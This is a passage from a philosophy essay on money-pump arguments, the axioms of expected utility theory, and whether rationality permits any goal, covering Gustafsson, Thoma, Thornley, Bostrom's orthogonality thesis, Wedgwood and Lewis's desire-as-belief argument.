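This premise concerns the content of a preference. By the swapping argument, a coherent agent can prefer "$20 poorer, with no way of avoiding it" to "$20 poorer, when I could have kept the $20", but Gustafsson would call this preference irrational. He accepts that this kind of restriction has a drawback. When he argues that it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake, he calls the restriction "a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory".

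Gustafsson needs the principle again when a cycle includes a non-practical preference, which no exploiter can use. For example, Maurice might prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to "home, having turned down Rome". Gustafsson says Maurice may rationally care about cowardice but not about the rejected alternative as such, so we should describe the outcome as "home, without being a coward". Someone could offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps on a day when he had already proved his courage, which makes a pump possible. But this requires us to decide first that cowardice is worth caring about and that the identity of the rejected alternative is not.

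The requirement is narrow, since it forbids only certain attitudes to options people no longer have or know they won't take. They may still want paperclips, the destruction of the world or agony on Tuesdays. Gustafsson can also say that every defender of the axioms needs some limit on splitting outcomes, and that a ban on caring about sunk costs is among the least controversial. But the philosopher's attitude isn't obviously a mistake. Many people would rather walk home than pay a taxi driver three times the usual fare, even if the ride were worth that much to them, because they hate being fleeced. If we allow that humiliation is worth avoiding, as cowardice is, the philosopher may count it as part of the outcome. Every pump the dean could build against her would then include the humiliation, and she would refuse to pay.

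A Humean could drop the requirement and settle for a weaker conclusion. The pump still works against anyone who has cyclic preferences, is willing to pay for what she prefers and doesn't mind paying for what she could have kept. This combination would then be irrational, though no single preference in it would be, and the argument would remain neutral. But the philosopher could avoid the combination either by giving up her cyclic preferences or by coming to mind such payments, so the argument would no longer show that everyone's preferences must be free of cycles.

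### Thoma's two standards

Thoma asks what has gone wrong when someone pays and gets nothing in return. If decision theory tells us how to get what we want, the person must have failed to get something she wanted, and we need to know what counts as wanting it. In Thoma's example, someone is looking for an apartment, and three are available at the same rent.

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
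| Apartment A | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Apartment B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Apartment C | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Each time, the apartment she prefers is better in two of the three respects. The rental agency lets her swap A for B, then B for C, and finally charges her $25 to swap C for A.

Most decision theorists judge choices by the agent's preferences over full outcomes. By this standard, A with a $25 fee is simply a fourth outcome in a longer cycle:

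A with the fee ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ A with the fee.

Whichever of the four outcomes she ends up with, she prefers another. Paying the fee frustrates one of her preferences, but so would living in C without paying, and we don't think that would be irrational. Thoma concludes that if preferences over outcomes are the standard, we can't explain what is wrong with paying.

In 2017 Thoma thought that no rule based only on such preferences could allow C and forbid A with the fee. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses one that does. The Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats, where one option beats another if the agent prefers it. Suppose the tenant also prefers B to A with the fee. Then A with the fee beats only C. A without the fee beats both A with the fee and C, so the rule forbids paying. C beats B, and neither of the options that beat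 C also beats B, so the rule allows C. If she applies the rule to the whole series of offers, she can keep her cyclic preferences without paying the agency, though she will have to refuse some swap that she would prefer to make.

Thoma still thinks that preferences over outcomes are the wrong standard. When we choose a home, we usually start with desires for space, a good view, a short commute and money, not with a ranking of apartments. We form a preference by weighing these desires against each other, and we can do this badly. Someone might even come to prefer A with the fee to A without it. Judged by her more basic desires, paying would still be irrational, because she could have had A for free and the fee gets her nothing else she wants.

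But this standard gives her no general reason to avoid cycles. Her desires for space, views and a short commute may not settle how to rank the three apartments, in which case several rankings serve them equally well. To keep her $25, she could turn down one swap she would prefer to make, without changing her cyclic preferences, or she could change her preferences for the afternoon. Thoma concludes that acyclic preferences are required only of agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across choices. Thoma reaches a similar conclusion about the part of expected utility theory that rules out the Allais preferences.

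If this is right, the money-pump argument does presuppose a particular end, though an unusual one. The argument works whether the tenant wants money or paperclips, but only if she also wants to be steady.

Gustafsson rejects both of the tenant's ways to avoid paying. If she has to change her preferences, he says, then the argument has succeeded against her original ones. And if she turns down a swap that she prefers all things considered, he says, she acts irrationally, because her preferences already include everything she cares about. His second reply assumes that her preferences settle what she wants, which Thoma denies. Thoma's view seems more natural in the tenant's case. If she stopped at B and said that she would slightly prefer C but had done enough swapping, we would hardly think she had failed to pursue her ends.

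### Is the loss only a symptom?

Some philosophers think that money-pump arguments don't depend on the payments. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes an earlier paper in which Gustafsson treated the exploiter as a dramatic device. We can leave him out and let the philosopher choose once from all three jobs. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, and this shows a defect in her preferences whether or not anyone profits from it. David Lewis said something similar about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Lewis thought the bets matter because they reveal that a person holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not because of the threat from dishonest bookmakers, who are rare and whose bets we can refuse.

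On this reading we no longer need to ask what the agent could pay with, or whether it minds paying, but we do need to say what the inconsistency is. Lewis could point to contradictory opinions. If preferences are judgments about which option is better, cyclic preferences are contradictory too, provided that "better than" is transitive, as Broome holds. If, as Hume thought, a passion represents nothing, it is harder to see how the philosopher's three preferences could contradict each other. They can't all guide a choice among the three jobs, but that doesn't make them contradictory.

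Levy doubts that cyclic preferences even cause a problem for the choice among all three jobs, because what someone prefers when she compares two of them may not tell us what she prefers when she can choose any of the three. Maurice, for example, can happily choose Rome without feeling like a coward when home, Rome and mountaineering are all available. Thoma adds that the argument risks being circular. It condemns cyclic preferences because they make it impossible to choose an option to which nothing is preferred, but choosing such an option is a sensible aim only for people whose preferences are already free of cycles. Thoma also thinks it matters that the exploited person pays. If the tenant ended up in any of the three apartments without having lost anything, we wouldn't feel that she had gone wrong.

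Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable even with foresight, but doubts that this proves them irrational. He compares them with beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight. If that happens, she expects to wake up thinking a certain theory is only 50 per cent likely. She now thinks the theory is 75 per cent likely even if she is brainwashed. This evening a bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair. One costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the theory is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. If she is, the bookmaker will offer in the morning to buy back the second bet for $10, which she will by then consider fair.

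If nobody brainwashes her, she loses $1 on the first bet. If someone does, she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, so she again loses $1 overall. Rabinowicz shows that with small bonuses for accepting each bet, a persistent bookmaker can exploit her even if she knows the whole plan. Yet she is right not to trust the opinions she would have after being brainwashed. To judge whether her beliefs are rational, we have to consider whether she has good grounds for them as well as how much money they might lose her.

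He makes the same point with a married couple who own things jointly. A wife prefers a boat to a car and a car to a caravan, while her husband prefers a caravan to a boat. A dealer can charge her a fee to swap their car for a boat, charge him to swap the boat for a caravan, and charge her again to swap the caravan for the car. The couple lose money, but neither has cyclic preferences or has chosen irrationally.

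Rabinowicz recognises that the comparison with the brainwashed woman is imperfect, because someone with cyclic preferences doesn't expect her preferences to get worse. Gustafsson makes a similar point about conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. The wife and husband want different things, while the philosopher wants the same things at every stage, so we would expect her to be able to cooperate with herself. This makes her loss harder to excuse, but it doesn't answer Rabinowicz's question about grounds. The tenant can give a sensible reason for each of her three preferences, and the agency's fees don't make those reasons any better or worse.

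### Pumps for incomplete preferences

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with utilities but don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem, also cited, shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Rohin Shah responded with a small theorem that if an agent has a price for every switch between two possible worlds, and nobody can profit by leading it in a circle, then its preferences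 are transitive. He acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

An agent who has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences over them. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

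A simple pump may catch her. She owns the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg with a dollar less. She didn't prefer what she gave up either time, yet she has lost a dollar. But nothing forces her to make either swap. Gustafsson therefore designed a series of four offers that is supposed to force her. She owns the egg, and the dealer will stop as soon as she accepts an offer:

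1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album with a page torn out.

She has no preference between the egg and the torn album, so she might accept the last offer. If she refuses the intact album, she risks ending up with the torn one, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the intact album. Gustafsson argues that she shouldn't take such a risk, so she would accept the intact album. When the dealer asks for $2, she is therefore choosing between the intact album and the egg with $2 less. She has no preference between these either, so she might pay. So if she refuses to pay $1, she risks paying $2, and again she can't get anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less. She therefore pays the dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

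Thornley suggests that a simple policy would protect her: never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refused the intact album, she would then refuse the torn one too. Refusing the album is therefore safe, and she can keep the egg without paying. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, because it restricts her choice only when she has no preference between the options.

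Gustafsson considers a similar policy and denies that rationality requires it. By the time the dealer offers the torn album, the intact one is gone, and she doesn't prefer the egg to the torn one. He can't see what would be irrational about taking the torn album, and he thinks she should guard against taking it even if she is certain she would refuse. This last claim is hard to accept, because if she knows she will keep the egg, it isn't clear what she is guarding against.

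Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires, while Thornley wants to know how advanced AI systems will behave. A machine could avoid losses by following the policy, whether or not rationality requires it. It could also avoid them by completing its preferences, so the threat of loss doesn't favour either solution.

The arguments for the other axioms depend partly on this dispute. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, full independence and continuity assume completeness, though his arguments against cycles and for a weak form of independence don't. For continuity he offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", because the exploiter has to take a tiny risk of giving something up. An agent with preferential gaps could therefore resist most of the case for expected utility theory, whatever it wanted.

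## Does the neutrality of the axioms show that any goal is rational?

An agent could satisfy every axiom, with no gaps in its preferences, and still have a goal that seems senseless to us. Since the axioms let it have that goal, it is tempting to conclude that the goal is rational. The argument would go like this:

1. The axioms of expected utility theory forbid no goal.
2. The axioms are all that rationality requires of an agent's goals.
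3. Therefore, rationality forbids no goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The swapping argument supports the first premise, if we set aside goals that involve absolute priorities or particular attitudes to risk. But no theorem supports the second premise. Even if a money pump argument could show that rationality requires us to obey the axioms, we would need another argument to show that it requires nothing else.

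The same inference fails for beliefs. Someone could consistently believe that the moon is made of glass if she changed enough of her other beliefs. Logic doesn't forbid this belief, but hardly anyone would call it rational, because she would have to ignore so much evidence. A Humean will reply that goals are different, because we can't have evidence for a goal. That may be true, but the reply relies on Hume's view of the passions, which he held two centuries before anyone wrote down the axioms, and not on the axioms themselves.

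### Capable agents with strange goals

People often confuse the conclusion of this argument with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that a machine could be far better than us at all of these and want only paperclips.

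Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding, citing Parfit's example of a man who ignores Tuesdays. He allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, but an agent might be superb at finding means to its ends and still lack what it needs to be moved by those facts. His thesis is about which agents could exist, and an agent with an irrational goal could exist.

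Only the claim that strange goals are rational depends on the neutrality of the axioms. If rationality requires us to obey the axioms, and one of them forbade wanting paperclips, wanting them would be irrational. But a capable machine might want them anyway, just as many capable people have the Allais preferences. Neutrality helps Bostrom only against someone who argues that a very intelligent machine would have to be coherent and coherence would make it give up paperclips. It doesn't show that engineers could build a very intelligent machine that wants paperclips, which depends on how minds work.

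Someone could still argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that it had no reason to make paperclips, and stop. This assumes that there are reasons that don't depend on what the machine wants, that skill at planning brings an ability to recognise them, and that recognising them would change what the machine wants. The axioms neither support nor contradict any of these assumptions.

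### The case for asking only for coherence

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Many people find it attractive because it assumes so little. We can criticise someone for taking the wrong train without defending a theory about where people should go.

In *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, Strandberg describes the usual neo-Humean view, on which deliberation starts from the desires a person already has, and it is rational for her to want something if it coheres with them. For example, if she wants to cure her toothache and knows that only a dentist can do it, she should want to see a dentist. Strandberg explains that someone who thinks certain basic desires are rational whatever else a person wants can accept this explanation of why she should want to see a dentist,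 but needs a second one for the basic desires. That person would have to say which desires these are and why they are rational even for people who don't have them.

However, instrumentalists need not accept the second premise as it stands. Fehige thinks that a person's ends depend on her feelings. Roughly, something is dear to her if picturing it fully and vividly, while calm and with nothing else on her mind, would please her. So a plumber's children can be dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. Acting rationally means looking after such things as well as one can. On this view, a man whose preferences coherently favour a career that he would take no pleasure in picturing this way is failing to serve his ends, though he breaks no axiom. A paperclip machine that felt nothing would have no ends. Fehige's instrumentalist still refuses to call anyone's ends irrational,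 but she bases this on a view about what ends are rather than on the axioms.

The neo-Humean view also faces a well-known objection, which Strandberg sets out. It assumes that we have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for us to want to do it. If what it is rational to want always depends on what we already want, then so do our reasons, and someone who doesn't care about other people would have no reason not to make their lives miserable. Strandberg thinks a neo-Humean can avoid this conclusion, because some principles of coherence might support the same desire in everyone, whether or not deliberation would lead each person to it. If so, even someone who thinks practical rationality is just coherence might reject the second premise, because coherence could require more than the axioms do.

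### Does rationality include responding to reasons?

Broome, in *Practical reason*, argues that being rational differs from doing what one's reasons require. He imagines a woman who intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin. If the glass contains petrol and nothing in her mind registers the difference, she is exactly as rational as she would be if it contained gin, but she ought not to drink it. Broome concludes that how rational we are depends only on our minds, while what we ought to do often depends on the world outside them.

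This separates rationality from reasons, which seems to help the second premise, but it doesn't protect strange goals, because a goal is part of the agent's mind. If two men with identical minds would both rather be in agony on Tuesday than in mild pain on Wednesday, we could call them equally irrational for that preference without contradicting Broome's argument. Under his own requirement of indifference, some preferences are irrational because of their content.

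Broome also thinks that rationality requires us to intend to do what we believe we ought to do. Suppose the paperclip machine believed that it ought to shut down its factory but did not intend to. It would be irrational by Broome's standard, though its preferences could still satisfy all four axioms, which don't mention such beliefs. A machine without this belief would not violate the requirement.

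Philosophers who identify rationality with responding to reasons can answer the petrol example in two ways. They can deny that rationality depends only on the mind, or they can hold that what we ought to do also depends only on the mind. Broome rejects both. A more modest proposal is that rationality means responding to the reasons we are aware of, or to what would be reasons if our beliefs were true. The woman with the glass then counts as rational, because everything she believes counts in favour of drinking, but Parfit's man doesn't, because he knows everything relevant about his operations and still chooses the agony. This proposal makes rationality depend on the mind, as Broome wants, without limiting it to coherence. But it assumes that the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it whether or not one cares, which a Humean will reject.

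In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip argues that coherence and responding to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality and that neither reduces to the other. The two might conflict when, for example, a detective has evidence that the butler did it, but also has good but misleading evidence that she is too tired to judge the case properly. If she responds to both, she might believe that the butler did it and that her evidence doesn't support this. Those beliefs don't cohere, even if she has good reasons for each.

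Worsnip also holds that attitudes are incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who has them, and is fully aware of having them, is disposed to give up at least one. The woman who needed groceries will find it hard to keep all three of her attitudes if she says to herself, "I'm going shopping, I can't go unless I get on my bike, and I'm not going to get on it." By contrast, the man who is indifferent to pain on every Tuesday, even once the day arrives, can describe his attitude in full and feel no pressure to change it. He is coherent by this test, but he could still be irrational in the other way.

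If Worsnip is right, the numbered argument depends on which kind of rationality we mean. If we mean coherence, the second premise is at least plausible, but the conclusion tells us only that a person can have any goal coherently, which is hardly more than the first premise. If we mean rationality as a whole, the conclusion is much more interesting, but the second premise is true only if no reasons bear on what we should want. Someone who already believes that doesn't need the axioms to persuade her, and someone who doubts it will learn nothing from them. (People who use the word "rational" only for coherence can still ask whether the man has any reason to choose the agony.)

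### Wedgwood's challenge to preferences

Wedgwood objects to the neo-Humean position by arguing that rational preferences, as neo-Humeans understand them, need not satisfy the axioms. To show this, he considers three things that "preferring" might mean.

Preferring one thing to another might mean liking it more. But our likings can conflict without being irrational. You might enjoy someone's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, so part of you would like to see him tonight and part of you would rather stay in. Such feelings don't form a single ranking. A Humean might reply that a preference is what you want all things considered. Wedgwood answers that this would have to come from reasoning, which makes it more like a choice or a judgment than a feeling.

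Preferring might instead mean choosing. Wedgwood borrows an example from Broome, in which someone can have a career in the army or the church and neither seems better. Both are acceptable to her, so she prefers neither. Then she gets a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary. She rules out the original army career because the new one is plainly better, but the church is still acceptable. With all three options, she would choose the church over the original army career, though she preferred neither when those were the only two. No fixed set of utilities can represent both facts.

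A Humean has a fairly good answer to this. She can say that we learn whether someone prefers one career to another by offering them just those two. By that test, the woman prefers the better-paid army career to the original one, and has no preference between either army career and the church. These preferences are incomplete, but they meet Jeffrey's weaker requirement because we can complete them coherently. The Humean would have to add that a choice from three options doesn't always reveal a preference between two of them.

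Finally, preferring A to B might mean judging that A is better. Suppose you are 60 per cent sure that A is better than B by one unit, and 40 per cent sure that B is better than A by twenty. You judge that A is probably better, but choosing it would be foolish, because B is better on average by (0.4 × 20) − (0.6 × 1) = 7.4 units. To connect preference with sensible choice, we have to say that you prefer whatever has more *expected* goodness, given your beliefs. Preferences of this kind satisfy the coherence axioms automatically. But then your beliefs about what is good explain your choices, and utility, as a measure of your preferences, adds nothing to the explanation. Wedgwood concludes that we should give up the neo-Humean theory and say that a rational choice maximises expected goodness.

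This conclusion matters for the second premise because we can criticise beliefs about what is good. On Wedgwood's view, rational choices depend on rational degrees of belief about value, so someone who was certain that paperclips were the only good thing would need grounds for that certainty as well as coherence.

But the argument works only if the three meanings are the only ones worth considering. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes preferences as overall comparative evaluations that combine with beliefs to determine what we choose. Wedgwood treats these evaluations as value judgments because Hausman doesn't explain how they differ. A Humean could reply that, unlike judgments, evaluations of this kind can't be true or false. Wedgwood also insists on mental states that we recognise in everyday life, yet his own theory relies on choiceworthiness, a kind of goodness made to fit the theory.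 He needs it because, with any ordinary good, it seems reasonable to prefer 100 units for certain to an even chance of 201 units or none, but maximising the expected amount of that good would require taking the gamble. If he may introduce a quantity because the theory needs it, it is hard to see why a Humean may not do the same.

### Lewis on desire and belief about the good

If believing something good were enough to make a rational person want it, we could criticise desires by criticising beliefs. Lewis tried to show that decision theory rules out one view of this kind. In *Desire as belief II*, he takes Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. His opponent thinks that beliefs about what is good necessarily bring desires with them.

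Lewis had stated the opposing view precisely in *Desire as belief*, which first appeared in 1988. Let V(A) be how much a rational person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good, and P her degrees of belief. The desire-as-belief thesis is that

V(A) = P(Å).

She wants A exactly as much as she is confident that A is good. Lewis objects that even if this equation holds now, it can fail once she learns something.

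Suppose she wonders whether her town will build a dam, and whether that would be good. At first she thinks the two questions are unrelated, and gives the dam a 50 per cent chance of being built and a 60 per cent chance of being good. A friend who knows both answers then tells her only that at least one is yes. She rules out the possibility that both are no and scales up the probabilities of the other three combinations in proportion, as the standard rule for updating beliefs requires.

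| | At first | After her friend speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Built, and not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not built, but would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |
| Probability that it is good | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Probability that it is good, given that it is built | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The contradiction comes from asking what would happen if she then learned that the town will build the dam:

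1. By the equation, she now desires the dam to degree P(Å), which is 0.75.
2. The equation must also hold after she learns that the dam will be built. Her desire would then equal P(Å | A), the probability that the dam is good given that it is built, which is 0.60.
3. Lewis assumes that merely learning that something is true doesn't change how desirable it is, a condition called Invariance.
4. So her desire before learning about the dam must equal her desire afterwards, and 0.75 must equal 0.60.

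At first the two probabilities happened to be the same, but what her friend said raised only one of them. Except in trivial cases, some piece of news will always do this, so a rational person who updates in the standard way can't go on satisfying the equation.

Lewis's argument for Invariance relies on Jeffrey's averaging rule. The weights in the average are the probabilities of the different ways the dam might get built, *given* that it gets built. Learning that it will be built doesn't change these weights.

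Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reply that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's own theory. Jeffrey measured a proposition's desirability by how welcome the news of its truth would be, and set the value of no news at zero. If you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will is barely news. Once you are certain, it is no news at all, so its desirability falls to zero even though you care about your life as much as before. Without Invariance, Lewis's fourth step doesn't follow.

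Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the original equation, for the simpler reason that it treats goodness as all or nothing. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation our desire to save her is close to 1. But we want to save both about twice as much as we want to save Ann alone, and no probability can be close to 2. If six friends had fallen in, and we wanted to save all six about six times as much as any one, the equation would limit our confidence that it would be good to save any one of them to about 1/6.

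Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version that allows degrees. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A).

On this view, a rational person desires A to the degree that she expects things to be good if A is true. We can be almost certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 10 and that saving both would be good to degree 20, and want to save both twice as much as we want to save Ann. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this view and go on disagreeing about what makes a world good.

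Broome's version may not avoid the problem entirely. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that if Jeffrey's number for A falls to zero when we learn A, the left side of the equation changes while the right side seems to stay the same. They answer that rescaling also changes which worlds count as "good to degree i", though not the order of the worlds from best to worst. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* presents a proof that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

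Other critics keep Invariance and question the halo. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis holds the proposition Å fixed while the person's beliefs change. If "the dam is good" means something like "I approve of the dam", the proposition it expresses may change with her state of mind, and the proof fails. Lewis thought this reply too easy, since we could always find some proposition with the right probability and call it Å. Reading "good" this way also raises the old worry that two people who argue about the dam would not really disagree, because each would be reporting her own approval.

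Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that if the equation is true, the probability that the dam is good must be the conditional probability that things turn out well given that the dam is built. The last two rows of our table could then never differ, and Lewis would be wrong to treat "built" and "good" as independent. But this conflicts with an earlier, still disputed proof by Lewis that no proposition can always have a probability equal to a conditional probability.

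One could also change the decision theory. Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) suggests measuring desire by what an act would cause instead of what it would be evidence for, which blocks Lewis's proof. In *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), Robert Williams shows that we can rebuild the proof for some common versions of this approach. He thinks it more promising to question the updating in the proof. It isn't obvious that someone could learn something purely factual without also changing her views about what is good.

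### Is decision theory neutral between theories of value?

Lewis had no mathematical objection to a stronger anti-Humean view, which he called Desire by Necessity. On this view there is one proposition G, that something objectively good happens, and every rational person desires A to the degree P(G | A). As Campbell notes, Lewis did not try to refute it. Anyone who satisfies this equation has an ordinary utility function, which assigns 1 to every world where G is true and 0 to the rest. The formula works just as well if G is the proposition that there are at least a million paperclips. It therefore can't settle whether only the person who desires objective good is rational, so an anti-Humean who says this has to explain what is special about objective good, and a Humean who denies it has to explain why it isn't special.

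The same freedom appears when people are unsure which moral theory is true. Many philosophers say they should choose the option with the highest expected value, averaged over the theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes replacing the value each theory assigns to an option with how much the person would desire that option supposing the theory were true. Both methods multiply these numbers by probabilities and add the results, but they could give different answers for a woman who thinks a strict theory might be correct but would care only moderately about obeying it.

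Accepting decision theory also does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. *What Would Lewis Do?* cites a 2009 survey in which fewer than 24 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, although many philosophers use something like standard decision theory. If an outcome can include the fact that someone broke a promise, a person can give that fact great weight.

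The theory does restrict the structure of value. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Someone who thinks careers in the army and the church are good in ways that can't be compared must give up completeness if her preferences follow her judgments. An anti-Humean who believes in absolute priorities or incomparable values therefore has a reason to reject an axiom, and so does a Humean who cares about things in either way.
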